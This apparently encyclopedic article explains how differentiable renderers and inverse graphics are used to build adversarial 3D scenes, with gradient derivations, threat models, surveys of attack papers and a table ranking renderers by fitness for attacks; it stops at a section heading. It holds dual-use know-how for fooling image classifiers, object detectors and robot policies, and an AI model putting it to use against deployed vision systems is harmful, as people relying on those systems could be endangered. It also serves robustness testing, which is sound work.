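# Adversarial Scenes Made with Differentiable Rendering and Inverse Graphics

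## What an adversarial scene is

An adversarial scene is a three-dimensional scene whose parameters are chosen so that its image makes a vision model fail. The scene parameters are the numbers that describe each object's shape, surface colour and material, the lighting, and the positions of the objects and the camera. The model being attacked or tested is called the victim model, and it may be an image classifier, an object detector or a robot's control policy. The idea comes from an earlier discovery about flat images.

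### From pixels to scenes

In 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a change to an image that people can hardly perceive could make a classifier give the wrong label. The same change could also fool a second network that had learned from different data. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a one-step recipe for such changes. Write x for the image, y for its correct label, θ for the network's weights and J for the cost that training tries to make small. The gradient of J with respect to x lists, for every pixel, how fast the cost rises as that pixel brightens. The recipe, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the cost:

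η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the network GoogLeNet with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints the method's best-known result, a photograph of a panda that the classifier labelled a gibbon.

Such small changes are enough because their effects add up. A network multiplies its inputs by weights and sums the products. If there are n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. For a fixed ε, this shift grows with n, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. Researchers still study the effect mathematically, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

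A pixel attack edits the image after the camera has taken it, which someone who can reach only the object in front of the camera cannot do. Paint, a lamp or fog changes many pixels together, and the pattern of change shifts whenever the camera moves. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) argued in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* that pixels measure light that has interacted with the geometry of a scene, so changing them one by one corresponds to no physical process. They concluded that tests based on pixel changes have "no security motivation".

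Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*. They made pixel attacks on 233 rendered images of everyday objects, all of which the early network AlexNet had classified correctly. For each attacked image, they searched for surface directions, lighting and material that would reproduce it. When they rendered the results, AlexNet still gave the wrong label in only 8 cases, and in the vast majority it gave the correct label again. A pixel attack can always be interpreted physically as a change of albedo (the surface's own colour) at every point, but in practice that means repainting the object with a very fine pattern lined up with one camera. The experiment used one simplified renderer and six settings of the optimiser, so a better search might have found more matches.

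Experiments had already shown that a pixel attack printed on paper could fool a classifier when a phone photographed it from almost directly in front. But Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues explained in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) that attacks made by the standard methods stop working once the viewpoint, the light and the camera noise vary.

### The composite function

The alternative is to search over the scene and let the pixels follow. Three functions then stand in a row. A renderer r turns the scene parameters Φ into an image I = r(Φ). The victim model f turns the image into an output, such as a probability for each class. A loss L turns the output into one number, which is low when the model fails in the desired way. The search tries to make the whole expression small:

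L(f(r(Φ)))

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier makes any mistake, so its loss can be the probability of the correct class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives one particular wrong answer, so its loss can be the negative logarithm of that answer's probability.

To lower the loss efficiently, the search needs to know how it responds to each parameter. A differentiable renderer makes this possible: besides the image, it supplies the derivative of the pixels with respect to the scene parameters. The chain rule of calculus joins that derivative to the one from the victim model:

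∂L/∂Φ = ∂L/∂I · ∂I/∂Φ

The factor ∂L/∂I comes from the victim model and gives the change in the loss per unit change in each pixel. Pixel attacks also use this factor. The factor ∂I/∂Φ comes from the renderer and gives the change in each pixel per unit change in each scene parameter. Multiplying the factors adds up each scene parameter's effect on the loss over all pixels.

Suppose a scene has one adjustable lamp and its image has two pixels. Turning the lamp up by one unit brightens the first pixel by 0.5 and the second by 0.1. The loss falls by 2 for each unit of brightness in the first pixel and rises by 4 for each unit in the second, so turning the lamp up by one unit changes the loss by 0.5 × (−2) + 0.1 × 4 = −0.6. An attacker trying to lower the loss should therefore turn the lamp up, even though brightening the second pixel raises the loss. A pixel attack would brighten the first pixel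 and darken the second, which this lamp cannot do. Scenes are harder to attack than images because their pixels cannot be changed independently. Consistent with this, Zeng and colleagues found that attacks on scene parameters succeeded less often than pixel attacks and needed more visible changes.

Having the gradient, the search takes a small step of size γ against it and renders again:

Φ ← Φ − γ · ∂L/∂Φ

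Liu and colleagues used a longer chain of derivatives to attack shape through a mesh, a surface built of triangles. The positions V of the triangle corners determine the direction N each triangle faces, which determines its shading. The gradient for shape is therefore ∂L/∂I · ∂I/∂N · ∂N/∂V. This formula leaves out how the image changes when a moving triangle hides or uncovers another surface. Other renderers approximate that change.

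*Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Based Cargo Occupancy Estimation via Differentiable 3D Simulation* (2025) gives a simple example of the whole loop. The victim is a classifier that estimates from an image how full a trailer is. At each step the program picks a trailer scene, places a printed patch somewhere on a surface in it and renders a colour image with the differentiable renderer Mitsuba 3. It then runs the classifier on the image, computes the loss and uses the gradient to change only the colours of the patch. Because the scene and the patch's position vary from step to step, the search favours a patch that works in many scenes and positions.

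Some renderers, such as the widely used 3D program Blender, don't provide derivatives. Zeng and colleagues also attacked scenes rendered in Blender by estimating the gradient. They nudged each parameter up and down, rendered both versions and compared the losses, which requires two renderings per parameter.

### A real scene to start from

The search has to begin somewhere. An artist can build the first scene by hand, and libraries of 3D models supply ready-made objects. Inverse graphics offers another route, the recovery of scene parameters from one or more images. Loper and Black (2014), in *OpenDR*, stated its simplest form as the minimisation of

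E(Φ) = ‖r(Φ) − I*‖²

where I* is the photograph. The renderer and its derivatives are the ones an attack would use, and only the loss differs. In recovery the loss measures the distance between the rendering and the photograph; in an attack it scores the output of the victim model. Gradient descent refines a reasonable first guess, Loper and Black noted, and other methods may have to provide that guess.

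Inverse graphics gives adversarial work an editable model of a real place or object. In a recovered scene, someone can change the sun, the camera or the paint on a car and leave the rest alone, whereas a photograph fixes all three. An attacker can prepare for a particular street, and a tester can check whether a detector that finds a parked van at noon would still find it at dusk. Every change starts from conditions that really occurred, which gives it a meaningful baseline. Errors in the reconstruction weaken these advantages, because the search for an adversarial scene may exploit a flaw that the real street lacks.

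### Who controls what

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) complained that papers on defences had mostly studied abstract games with no link to a specific security concern. They defined an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles an unmodified input. Some attackers must make changes that no human can detect, others only need to avoid arousing suspicion, and a few face neither limit. Gilmer and colleagues added that if an attacker could reach the same end more easily without causing a labelling error, the game probably leaves out something about the system's security.

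What an attacker can change in a scene depends on which parts of it they control. The owner of a car can repaint it but can't choose the weather or the angle of a passing camera, so the paint has to work under many combinations of the two. Someone who manufactures or 3D-prints an object also controls its shape. An intruder might move a lamp indoors, but an attacker outdoors can't change the position of the sun. Attackers can also alter objects within a robot's reach. *Tex3D* (2026) optimises the surface colours of such objects to attack policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements.

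An attacker may also control the scene file. 3D Gaussian Splatting (3DGS) stores a scene as many coloured, semi-transparent ellipsoids fitted to photographs, and people share these files online. *ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who downloads such a file, alters it and passes it on to someone whose software will render it. In one of the paper's examples, a car looks normal from the ground and like road surface from above. The paper limits its claim to the digital setting and leaves printed objects to future work. Its result therefore matters to people who train or test systems on downloaded scenes, but it is little evidence about cars on real roads.

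What an attacker knows matters as much as what they control. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's internals and can compute ∂L/∂I exactly. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a gradient-based attack that directly adjusts the ellipsoids of a 3DGS scene. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Hull and colleagues made their adversarial scene without querying any detector. They described the false appearance in words, had an image generator paint it into chosen views, and refitted the scene to those views. Access to the renderer is rarely in doubt because attackers usually run their own, but they have to worry about whether the real camera and light behave as their renderer does.

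A tester can run the same program with no attacker in mind. A tester who owns the model has white-box access and can vary every parameter at once, including the sun. Zeng and colleagues sketched this use by dividing 14 parameters into lighting, rotation, position and colour, then applying every combination of the four groups to see which caused a failure. For one image, rotating the object had little effect by itself but a large effect once its colour had also changed. An attacker may need only one scene that works reliably, but a tester also needs to know how often similar scenes occur, which a search for the worst case does not measure.

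### Development of the field

Before 2014, researchers had differentiated models of image formation for faces, hands and planetary surfaces, but mostly manually and for one problem at a time. Loper and Black's OpenDR differentiated the renderer itself, which gave approximate derivatives for any problem expressed as rendering. In their survey *Differentiable Rendering*, Kato, Beker and colleagues (2020) call OpenDR the first general-purpose differentiable renderer. They trace the field's development from OpenDR to faster mesh renderers, such as Neural 3D Mesh Renderer and Soft Rasterizer, and to programs that simulate light bouncing between surfaces.

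Attacks followed three years later. Athalye and colleagues treated each rendered pixel as a weighted sum of points on the object's texture, plus a constant, and differentiated that sum. A classifier labeled their 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Later in 2017, Zeng and colleagues extended the attack to surface direction, material and lighting, and in 2018 Liu and colleagues added the positions of mesh corners. Both papers appeared at major conferences in 2019, which may be why some accounts date the field from that year.

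*RenderBender*, a survey by Hull, Wang and colleagues (2025) from the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, covers 28 works and classes 24 as attack papers. Texture is the most common thing to manipulate, with 15 works, followed by geometry (7), pose (5), illumination (2) and sensors such as the camera (1). These figures add up to 30 because some works manipulate more than one thing. The goal is a wrong class in 18 of the papers, a missed or faulty detection in 17, an error in estimated motion in one and an error in estimated depth in one.

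The total of 24 is imprecise. It includes a literature review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), and two general papers on machine-learning security from 2016, which predate the survey's starting date for such attacks. It also omits the turtle paper. Still, the gaps in the ranking are large enough that a few corrections wouldn't change it, and much more is known about attacks that alter texture than about attacks that alter lighting. The survey attributes the shortage of lighting attacks to a lack of tools that control light realistically across a whole scene.

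According to *UNDREAM* (2025), researchers have had to choose between differentiable renderers with limited scenes and realistic simulators, such as the driving simulator CARLA, that supply no gradients. *UNDREAM* proposes a way to connect the two. According to *ALLUDE* (2026), each attack has tended to come with its own renderer, texture format and detector, so nobody can evaluate a texture from one system in another without rebuilding part of the pipeline. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

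### The parts of the pipeline

Most of the published systems share the same parts, though not every system has all of them:

1. A scene model, built by hand or recovered from photographs, supplies the starting parameters.
2. A renderer turns the parameters into an image and, if it is differentiable, passes gradients back.
3. The victim model processes the image, and a loss scores its output.
4. A search procedure changes the parameters, often averaging over many viewpoints and lighting conditions.
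5. Constraints keep the shape, colours and light within realistic or manufacturable limits.
6. A final trial exposes the result to conditions outside the search, such as another model, another renderer or a real camera.

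## How a renderer passes gradients back to the scene

An attack on a scene needs ∂I/∂Φ, the derivative of the image with respect to the scene parameters. A renderer can compute this easily for some parameters, such as surface colour, but needs special methods for parameters that move an outline or a shadow. The families of differentiable renderers differ mainly in how they handle these harder parameters.

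### The rendering equation

Realistic renderers start from an equation that the computer scientist James Kajiya published in 1986. For a point p on a surface, it gives the light that leaves in the direction ω_o:

L_o(p, ω_o) = L_e(p, ω_o) + ∫ f_r(p, ω_i, ω_o) · L_i(p, ω_i) · (ω_i · n) dω_i

L_o is the outgoing light. L_e is the light the surface emits, which is zero unless the surface is something like a lamp or a screen. The integral adds up the light L_i arriving from each direction ω_i in the hemisphere above the surface. The reflectance function f_r (often called the BRDF) describes how strongly the material reflects light from ω_i towards ω_o. A matt material has the same f_r in all directions, while a shiny one has a peak near the mirror direction. The last factor is the cosine of the angle between the incoming light and the surface normal n (the direction the surface faces), which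 accounts for slanting light spreading over a larger area.

The light arriving at p has usually come from another surface, where the same equation holds. A global-illumination renderer follows light through many bounces, which produces reflections and the tint that a red wall gives to a white floor. A local renderer counts only light that travels from a source to a surface and then to the camera. To get shadows, it has to multiply each source's light by a visibility term V, as *VisibilitySplat* (2026) does. V is 1 when nothing stands between the source and the surface, and 0 when something blocks the light completely. In both kinds of renderer, a pixel's value is an average of L_o over the part of the scene that the pixel covers.

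### Shading is smooth and visibility jumps

Kato and colleagues divide the rendering of a mesh into two steps. For each pixel, the renderer first finds the triangle nearest to the camera, then computes a colour from that triangle's material, its orientation and the light. The second step consists of sums, products and smooth functions, so it can be differentiated. For a matt surface under one lamp, brightness is proportional to albedo × lamp intensity × the cosine of the angle between the surface normal and the direction to the lamp, so the derivative with respect to albedo is proportional to lamp intensity × that cosine. The first step returns the index of a triangle. As the scene moves, this index stays constant for a while and then jumps to another value, so it has no useful derivative.

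Suppose a surface of brightness 0.9 covers a fraction x of a pixel, and a background of brightness 0.1 fills the rest. The pixel's exact value is 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x, and its derivative with respect to x is 0.8. A renderer that samples only the pixel's centre returns 0.1 until the surface reaches the centre and 0.9 afterwards, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. As *GenDR* (2022) points out, an ordinary renderer is already differentiable almost everywhere, but its gradients are not necessarily useful.

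Taking more samples doesn't help. The average of a hundred random samples is close to 0.1 + 0.8x, but each sample is either 0.9 or 0.1 and has a derivative of zero, so the average derivative is also zero. *Real Cameras are Radiometric* (2026) gives the general rule that when a parameter moves the discontinuities inside an integral, the integral's derivative contains a boundary term. Automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in a program, misses this term if the program estimates the integral by sampling.

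*Constant-Memory Differentiable Light Tracing* (2026) compares optimisation with and without the boundary term. In its scene, a glass sphere focuses light onto a floor, and a bar outside the picture casts a hard-edged stripe across the bright patch. The experimenters shifted the bar sideways by 0.128 units and had an optimiser try to recover its position from the image. With the boundary term, the bar returned to within 0.0001 units of the right place in about 40 steps. Without it, the gradient was zero and the bar did not move.

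The boundary term matters for the gradients of shape, object pose, the camera and the position of any lamp that casts a shadow. Gradients for surface colour are usable without it. When the centre sample hits the surface, the derivative of the pixel with respect to the surface's brightness is 1. The exact value is x, so this estimate is crude, but it has the right sign. This is probably one reason why so many published attacks change texture.

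### An analytic renderer with fixed visibility

In their 2018 work on adversarial lighting and shape, Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that visibility does not change. They also assumed that all surfaces are matt, light sources are far away, light reflects only once before reaching the camera and each triangle has one colour. These assumptions simplified the rendering equation enough for them to differentiate it by hand.

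On a matt surface, f_r becomes a constant, the albedo ρ. Distant light depends only on its direction, so L_i becomes a function u(ω). If the surface emits nothing, the brightness is

R(n) = ρ ∫ u(ω) · max(ω · n, 0) dω

The maximum removes light from behind the surface, so the integral can run over the whole sphere of directions. Both functions inside the integral depend only on direction, so each can be written as a weighted sum of spherical harmonics Y_lm. These are smooth functions on the sphere that play the role sine waves play for sound. The degree l sets how fine the detail is, and there are 2l + 1 functions of each degree. The integral of the product of two different harmonics is zero, and the integral of each one squared is one. The whole integral therefore collapses into a sum:

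R(n) = ρ Σ U_lm · A_l · Y_lm(n)

The numbers U_lm describe the lighting. The weights A_l come from the cosine and never change: they are π, 2π/3 and π/4 for degrees 0, 1 and 2, then zero for every odd degree from 3 upwards, and −π/24 for degree 4. The derivatives follow directly:

∂R/∂U_lm = ρ · A_l · Y_lm(n)

∂R/∂ρ = Σ U_lm · A_l · Y_lm(n)

The weights limit what an attacker can do with light. Liu and colleagues used 49 lighting numbers for each colour channel, covering degrees 0 to 6. The 18 numbers of degrees 3 and 5 have zero weight, so they can't affect the image, and those of degrees 4 and 6 have little effect. A matt surface blurs the light that falls on it, so the attacker can make only broad changes. For outdoor scenes, the paper adds another link to the chain by making U_lm depend on the two angles of the sun and the haziness of the air.

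Shape enters through the normal. If a corner v of a triangle moves, the triangle's unit normal changes by

∂n/∂v = − h nᵀ / ‖h‖²

where h is the shortest vector from the opposite edge to the corner. Multiplying nᵀ by a small movement of the corner picks out the part of the movement perpendicular to the triangle, which tips the triangle about its opposite edge. If the corner is 2 units from that edge and rises by 0.1, the normal tilts by about 0.1/2 = 0.05 radians, or 3 degrees. The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would be correct only if h pointed the other way. The smaller the triangle, the more it tilts for a given movement, so on a fine mesh small displacements can change the shading a lot. Liu and colleagues subdivided their meshes to more than 10,000 corners before attacking them.

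A corner gets no gradient for sliding within the plane of its triangle, even if it lies on the object's outline. Liu and colleagues justified this by arguing that an infinitely small movement does not change what is visible. That holds for a pixel sampled at one point, but the exact value of the pixel in the example above changes at a rate of 0.8. Their derivatives are therefore exact for the shading model but biased for shape as a whole. In return, the method is fast and noise-free. It handled problems with more than 100,000 variables, whereas OpenDR ran out of memory above 3,500. Finding an adversarial scene usually took fewer than ten steps and a few seconds.

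### Approximate gradients for ordinary rasterisers

A rasteriser projects each triangle onto the pixel grid and keeps the nearest one at each pixel. OpenDR and Neural 3D Mesh Renderer do not change this process, and compute an approximate derivative from the finished image.

OpenDR measures how brightness changes from one pixel to the next and assumes that this pattern moves with the surface. For example, a bright surface on the left might produce a row of pixels with the values 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. A simple filter subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour and halves the result, which gives −0.4 at both middle pixels. By this estimate, moving the surface to the right raises each of them by 0.4 per pixel of movement. The total of 0.8 is correct, but the exact derivative would put all of it in the pixel that the edge is crossing.

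The assumption fails for anything that does not move with the surface. *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering* (Laine, Hellsten and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a flat shiny surface sliding sideways. The highlight should stay where it is, but OpenDR's gradient implies that it slides with the surface. The paper adds that OpenDR can't differentiate with respect to textures, which rules it out for most attacks on surface colour.

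*Neural 3D Mesh Renderer* (Kato, Ushiku and Harada, 2017) replaces the jump with a ramp. If an edge has to move a distance δ to reach the centre of a pixel, and the pixel's brightness would then change by 0.8, the renderer uses 0.8/δ as the derivative. In the one-pixel example with x = 0.2, the edge is 0.3 pixels from the centre, so the renderer gives 2.7 where the exact value is 0.8. An edge two pixels away still gets a derivative of 0.4, although the exact value is zero. This nonzero derivative helps move an outline towards a distant target. The renderer passes the gradient on only if the change in colour would reduce the loss.

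Neural 3D Mesh Renderer first used non-local gradients because, according to Kato and colleagues' survey, OpenDR's gradients come only from pixels near a boundary, which may leave the optimiser stuck in a poor solution. Its developers later returned to local gradients to save computation. The renderer also computes derivatives for textures and for the strength and direction of a simple light, but it doesn't compute shadows. Both renderers produce sharp, noise-free images, but they pass no gradients to triangles hidden behind others. The size of their shape gradients only roughly indicates how much the loss will change.

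### Soft rasterisation

Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Soft Rasterizer*, changed the image instead of the derivative. In their renderer, SoftRas, every triangle j has some influence on every pixel i:

D_ij = sigmoid(± d² / σ)

Here d is the distance from the pixel to the triangle's nearest edge, with a plus sign inside the triangle and a minus sign outside. The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and σ sets the width of the blur. At a distance of √σ from the edge, the influence is 0.73 inside and 0.27 outside, where an ordinary rasteriser would use 1 and 0.

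SoftRas softens the choice of the nearest triangle in the same way. The colour of a pixel is a weighted average of the colours of all triangles and the background, and each triangle's weight is proportional to D_ij · exp(z_j/γ), where z_j is larger for nearer triangles. As γ shrinks towards zero, the weight of the nearest triangle approaches one. When γ is above zero, hidden triangles also receive gradients, and so does the depth of each triangle. OpenDR and Neural 3D Mesh Renderer can't adjust depth.

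The gradients match the rendered image, but the image is inaccurate. Laine and colleagues pointed out that opaque objects become partly transparent near their outlines, and that the user has to balance image quality against gradient quality by tuning σ and γ. *CubicSplat* (Liu et al., 2026) describes the same trade-off between a softened image and smooth gradients. In an attack, the victim model receives images that no camera would produce, and the search for an adversarial scene may come to rely on the blur. A tester can check for this by rendering the finished scene again with an ordinary renderer.

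A better search may also replace much of what the blur provides. The SoftRas paper tested the recovery of a coloured cube's orientation, a task with many misleading partial solutions, and its best average error was 63.57°. Laine and colleagues repeated the task with sharp images and added random noise to the orientation during the search, which gave an error of 48.62°. Choosing a good starting orientation before the search reduced the error to 22.49°, and exploiting the cube's symmetries reduced it to 2.61°. This evidence is limited to one toy problem, tested by the makers of a rival renderer.

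*Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D* (2020) presents a more flexible renderer of this kind. One component selects the triangles that affect each pixel, and another computes the colours. Users can replace either component and limit the blur and the number of triangles per pixel, which also limits the computation required.

### Antialiased rasterisation

Laine and colleagues' renderer, nvdiffrast, makes outlines differentiable with antialiasing, an old graphics technique that smooths jagged edges by mixing the colours on either side. After shading the image, nvdiffrast finds neighbouring pixels that show different triangles. If the outline of the nearer triangle passes between the pixels' centres, nvdiffrast blends one pixel's colour into the other. The blend grows steadily from 0, when the outline is midway between the centres, to 50%, when it reaches a centre.

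In the one-pixel example, this rule gives the exact answer for a vertical edge. When x is less than 0.5, the pixel's centre shows the background and the renderer mixes in a fraction x of the surface, which gives 0.1 + 0.8x. When x is more than 0.5, the centre shows the surface and the renderer mixes in a fraction 1 − x of the background, which gives the same expression. The derivative is 0.8 in both cases. The rule is less accurate for diagonal edges. If a long diagonal edge passes exactly between two centres, the estimated coverage is wrong by an eighth of a pixel.

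When a triangle on the outline is so small that no pixel centre falls on it, nvdiffrast misses that part of the outline and supplies no gradient there. To test how much this matters, Laine and colleagues recovered the shape and colours of a cube from images of only 4 by 4 pixels, in which the average triangle covered about half a pixel. They had to discard about a quarter of the runs because the mesh had folded through itself. The search failed at 2 by 2 pixels.

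For attacks on surface colour, how nvdiffrast reads textures matters more than how it handles outlines. A pixel on a distant object covers many points of the texture. If the renderer reads only one of them, that point receives the pixel's entire gradient. Nvdiffrast stores the texture at several levels of detail, reads the level that fits the distance, and spreads the gradient over all the points that contributed. Laine and colleagues tested this by recovering the texture of a sphere placed at distances from 1.5 to 50 units. The recovered texture scored 32.9 decibels with the levels and 25.6 without them, where higher means closer to the original. An attacker who wants one paint pattern to work both near and far faces the same problem.

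nvdiffrast is fast enough to make long searches practical. In its developers' benchmark, it took 4.1 milliseconds to render an image of about a million pixels showing 308,170 triangles, including gradients. PyTorch3D took 439 milliseconds and SoftRas took 4,857. These renderers are usually limited to local shading, and simulating light that bounces between surfaces requires ray tracing.

Later work builds on this approach. *VISTA* (2026) uses antialiased coverage to pass gradients to the camera position. According to *Elastic Triangle Splatting* (2026), the renderer DRTK computes gradients at visibility boundaries without altering the image. *DiffSoup* (2026) handles outlines that come from a transparency mask instead of a triangle's edge, such as the outline of a leaf drawn on a flat rectangle. Earlier methods missed these outlines because they compared triangle ID numbers, which are the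 same on both sides of the boundary.

### Physically based ray tracing

A ray tracer follows rays from the camera into the scene and estimates the rendering equation by random (Monte Carlo) sampling. Li, Aittala and colleagues (2018) were the first to differentiate such a renderer, redner, with respect to arbitrary scene parameters, in *Differentiable Monte Carlo Ray Tracing through Edge Sampling*. They also tried using it to generate adversarial examples.

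Their method divides the derivative of a pixel into two integrals:

∂I/∂Φ = ∫ ∂f/∂Φ dA + ∫ (f₁ − f₂) · v ds

The first integral runs over the area of the pixel and covers smooth changes in the shading f, which automatic differentiation handles. The second runs along the visible edges and multiplies the difference in brightness between the two sides, f₁ − f₂, by the speed v at which the edge moves into side 2 as the parameter changes. In the one-pixel example, the first integral is zero. The edge has length 1, the difference is 0.9 − 0.1 and the speed is 1, so the second integral is 0.8.

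The program estimates the second integral by picking random points on edges and tracing a ray on each side. If another surface hides the edge, the two rays return the same colour and the point contributes nothing. The method also works for shadows. From a point on the floor, the edge of an object separates the visible part of a lamp from the hidden part, so the same calculation gives how the shadow changes when the object moves.

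On average, the estimate equals the true derivative, but any single estimate is noisy. Li and colleagues reported that their method took from a second to a minute, about 10 to 20 times as long as rendering the image alone. The method doesn't allow point-like lamps or perfect mirrors, so they approximated these with small lamps and very smooth surfaces. Finding all the relevant edges is difficult in a large scene.

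A year later, *Reparameterizing Discontinuous Integrands for Differentiable Rendering* (Loubet, Holzschuch and Jakob) avoided the search for edges by letting the samples move with them. In the one-pixel example, the samples move as if fixed to a rubber sheet that is pinned to the edge. When x increases, the sheet stretches to the left of the edge and shrinks to the right, so no sample crosses the edge or changes colour. The samples on the bright side now represent more area and the others less, and differentiating these weights gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

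It is hard to find a stretch that follows every edge in a complicated scene. Laine and colleagues noted that the original version gives correct gradients only when four samples are enough to identify what is in front of what, and that users can reduce the error only by accepting more noise. *Unbiased Warped-Area Sampling for Differentiable Rendering* (Bangaru, Li and Durand, 2020) removed the systematic error. Mitsuba 3 offers a newer boundary method from *Projective Sampling for Differentiable Rendering of Geometry*. This method shifts ordinary light paths onto nearby outlines to find edge points worth sampling.

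*Integrating Learned Priors through Prior-Space Reparameterization for Physically Based Inverse Rendering* (2026) illustrates current practice with Mitsuba 3. Each step uses 32 samples per pixel for the image, another 32 for the smooth part of the derivative, and 8 each for directly visible edges and for edges that affect the image through shadows or reflections. The program also reduces the largest 1% of the corner gradients. The researchers made three changes to Mitsuba's gradient code, one of which removed false differences in brightness at creases in the mesh. None of these changes affects the image, so looking at the renderings could not have revealed the faults. Anyone attacking shape with such a renderer should compare a few gradients with the effect of actually moving the object.

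Some recent work still omits the boundary term on purpose. *Physically Based Rendering in the Latent Space* (2026) assumes that its scene parameters do not move any discontinuities. It can then use path replay, which saves a large amount of memory by recomputing light paths when they are needed instead of storing them. Omitting the term is also reasonable for an attack that changes only paint or the brightness of a lamp.

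### Volume rendering and splatting

A scene without hard surfaces has no sharp outlines to differentiate. Neural radiance fields (NeRF) and 3D Gaussian Splatting both take this route. They usually get their scene from photographs, but they compute a pixel in the same way whatever its origin. The renderer collects the samples or ellipsoids that lie along the line of sight, orders them from front to back and blends them:

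C = Σ c_i · α_i · T_i, where T_i = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_(i−1))

Here c_i is the colour of layer i, α_i is its opacity, and T_i is the fraction of light that passes through all the layers in front of it. In a NeRF, a network supplies a colour and a density at each sampled point, and α_i = 1 − exp(−density × spacing between samples). In 3DGS, each ellipsoid appears in the image as a soft elliptical spot with opacity

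α_i = o_i · exp(−½ dᵀ S⁻¹ d)

where o_i is the ellipsoid's maximum opacity, d is the offset of the pixel from the centre of the spot, and the matrix S describes the spot's width and direction.

Every step is smooth, so the pixel has a derivative with respect to each layer's colour and opacity. The derivative is α_i · T_i for colour and T_i · (c_i − b_i) for opacity, where b_i is the blended colour of everything behind the layer. For example, a layer of brightness 0.9 and opacity α in front of a background of brightness 0.1 gives C = 0.1 + 0.8α, the same formula as in the one-pixel example but with opacity in place of coverage.

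Position also gets a gradient, because each spot in 3DGS fades out gradually. At a distance of 2 pixels from the centre of a round spot with variance S = 4 and o = 1, the opacity is 0.61. Moving the spot towards the pixel raises the opacity by about 0.30 per pixel, and the brightness by 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24. The brightness still jumps slightly when two ellipsoids swap places in the front-to-back order. Layers behind an opaque surface get almost no gradient because their T_i is close to zero.

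The main restriction is that standard NeRF and 3DGS scenes store the colours the cameras recorded, including that day's sunlight and shadows, so they have no separate light source for an attacker to adjust. Relightable versions separate the material from the light and return to the rendering equation. *VisibilitySplat* does this for 3DGS, but it fixes one reflectance value and leaves out metallic materials because photographs don't contain enough information to determine every unknown. NeRF also takes more computation to render because it runs its network many times for each pixel, whereas 3DGS only projects and blends its ellipsoids, which a graphics card can do in real time.

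The distinction between meshes and splats has become less clear. *ADELE* (2026) describes a concurrent method that turns a mesh into blended, semi-transparent layers, and notes that blending in general lets gradients reach hidden surfaces but is slower.

### Learned rendering networks

A neural network can also learn to render from examples of scene parameters and finished images. Such a network is differentiable by construction, and Zeng and colleagues used one in their 2017 attacks. Liu and colleagues objected that a learned renderer is biased towards the style of its training images and that its derivatives are inaccurate because it learns imperfectly. They also said that one of Zeng and colleagues' attacks took 12 minutes on average. Liu and colleagues had an interest in the comparison because they developed a competing renderer, but their point about derivatives is sound.

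A network can reproduce images well and still give poor gradients. Suppose a learned renderer returns 0.1 + 0.8x + 0.01 · sin(100x) for the pixel in the example. The brightness is off by at most 0.01, too little to notice. But the derivative is 0.8 + cos(100x), which swings between −0.2 and 1.8 instead of staying at 0.8, and sometimes has the wrong sign. A search that follows this gradient may also settle on a scene that works only because of the network's errors. The attacker can check for this by rendering the scene with a conventional program.

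### Choosing a renderer for an attack

The survey *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing* (2026) lists Mitsuba, nvdiffrast, PyTorch3D and Kaolin as the main tools for differentiable mesh rendering. An attacker or tester can use a fast renderer for the search and a more accurate one for the final check.

| Family | Parameters with usable gradients | Main errors and cost | Fit for in an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
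| Analytic shading (Liu and colleagues) | Distant light, surface colour, tilt of triangles | No moving outlines, shadows or highlights; very fast | Changes to broad lighting or fine relief on matt objects |
| Approximate raster gradients (OpenDR, Neural 3D Mesh Renderer) | Shape, pose and simple light; texture only in the second | Sharp image, but rough gradients at outlines; no noise | Understanding or repeating early attacks |
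| Soft rasterisation (SoftRas, PyTorch3D) | Shape, pose, depth and colour, including hidden triangles | Blurred image unless tuned; slow on large meshes | Large changes of shape or pose, with a sharp rendering as a check |
| Antialiased rasterisation (nvdiffrast) | Texture, shape, camera, local light | Small errors at outlines; no bounced light; very fast | Long searches for a texture that works at many angles and distances |
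| Physically based ray tracing (redner, Mitsuba 3) | Nearly all, including objects and lamps that cast shadows | Noisy gradients; slow | Attacks that depend on shadows, reflections or lamp position |
| Volume rendering and splatting (NeRF, 3DGS) | Colour, opacity, position, camera | Recorded light fixed in standard versions; NeRF slow, 3DGS fast | Changes to a captured scene under its original light |
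| Learned rendering networks | Whatever the network accepts as input | Bias towards training images; unreliable derivatives | Cases with no usable differentiable renderer, with an independent rendering as a check |

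## How a real scene becomes an editable model

An attack on a particular street or car requires an editable model of it, which inverse graphics recovers from photographs. Many combinations of shape, paint, light and camera position produce the same pixels, so every method needs extra information. This may come from a network trained on thousands of similar scenes, from more photographs, or from assumptions about how materials reflect light. The source of this information determines what an attacker can edit and which errors the edited scene will contain.

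### De-rendering one image with a network

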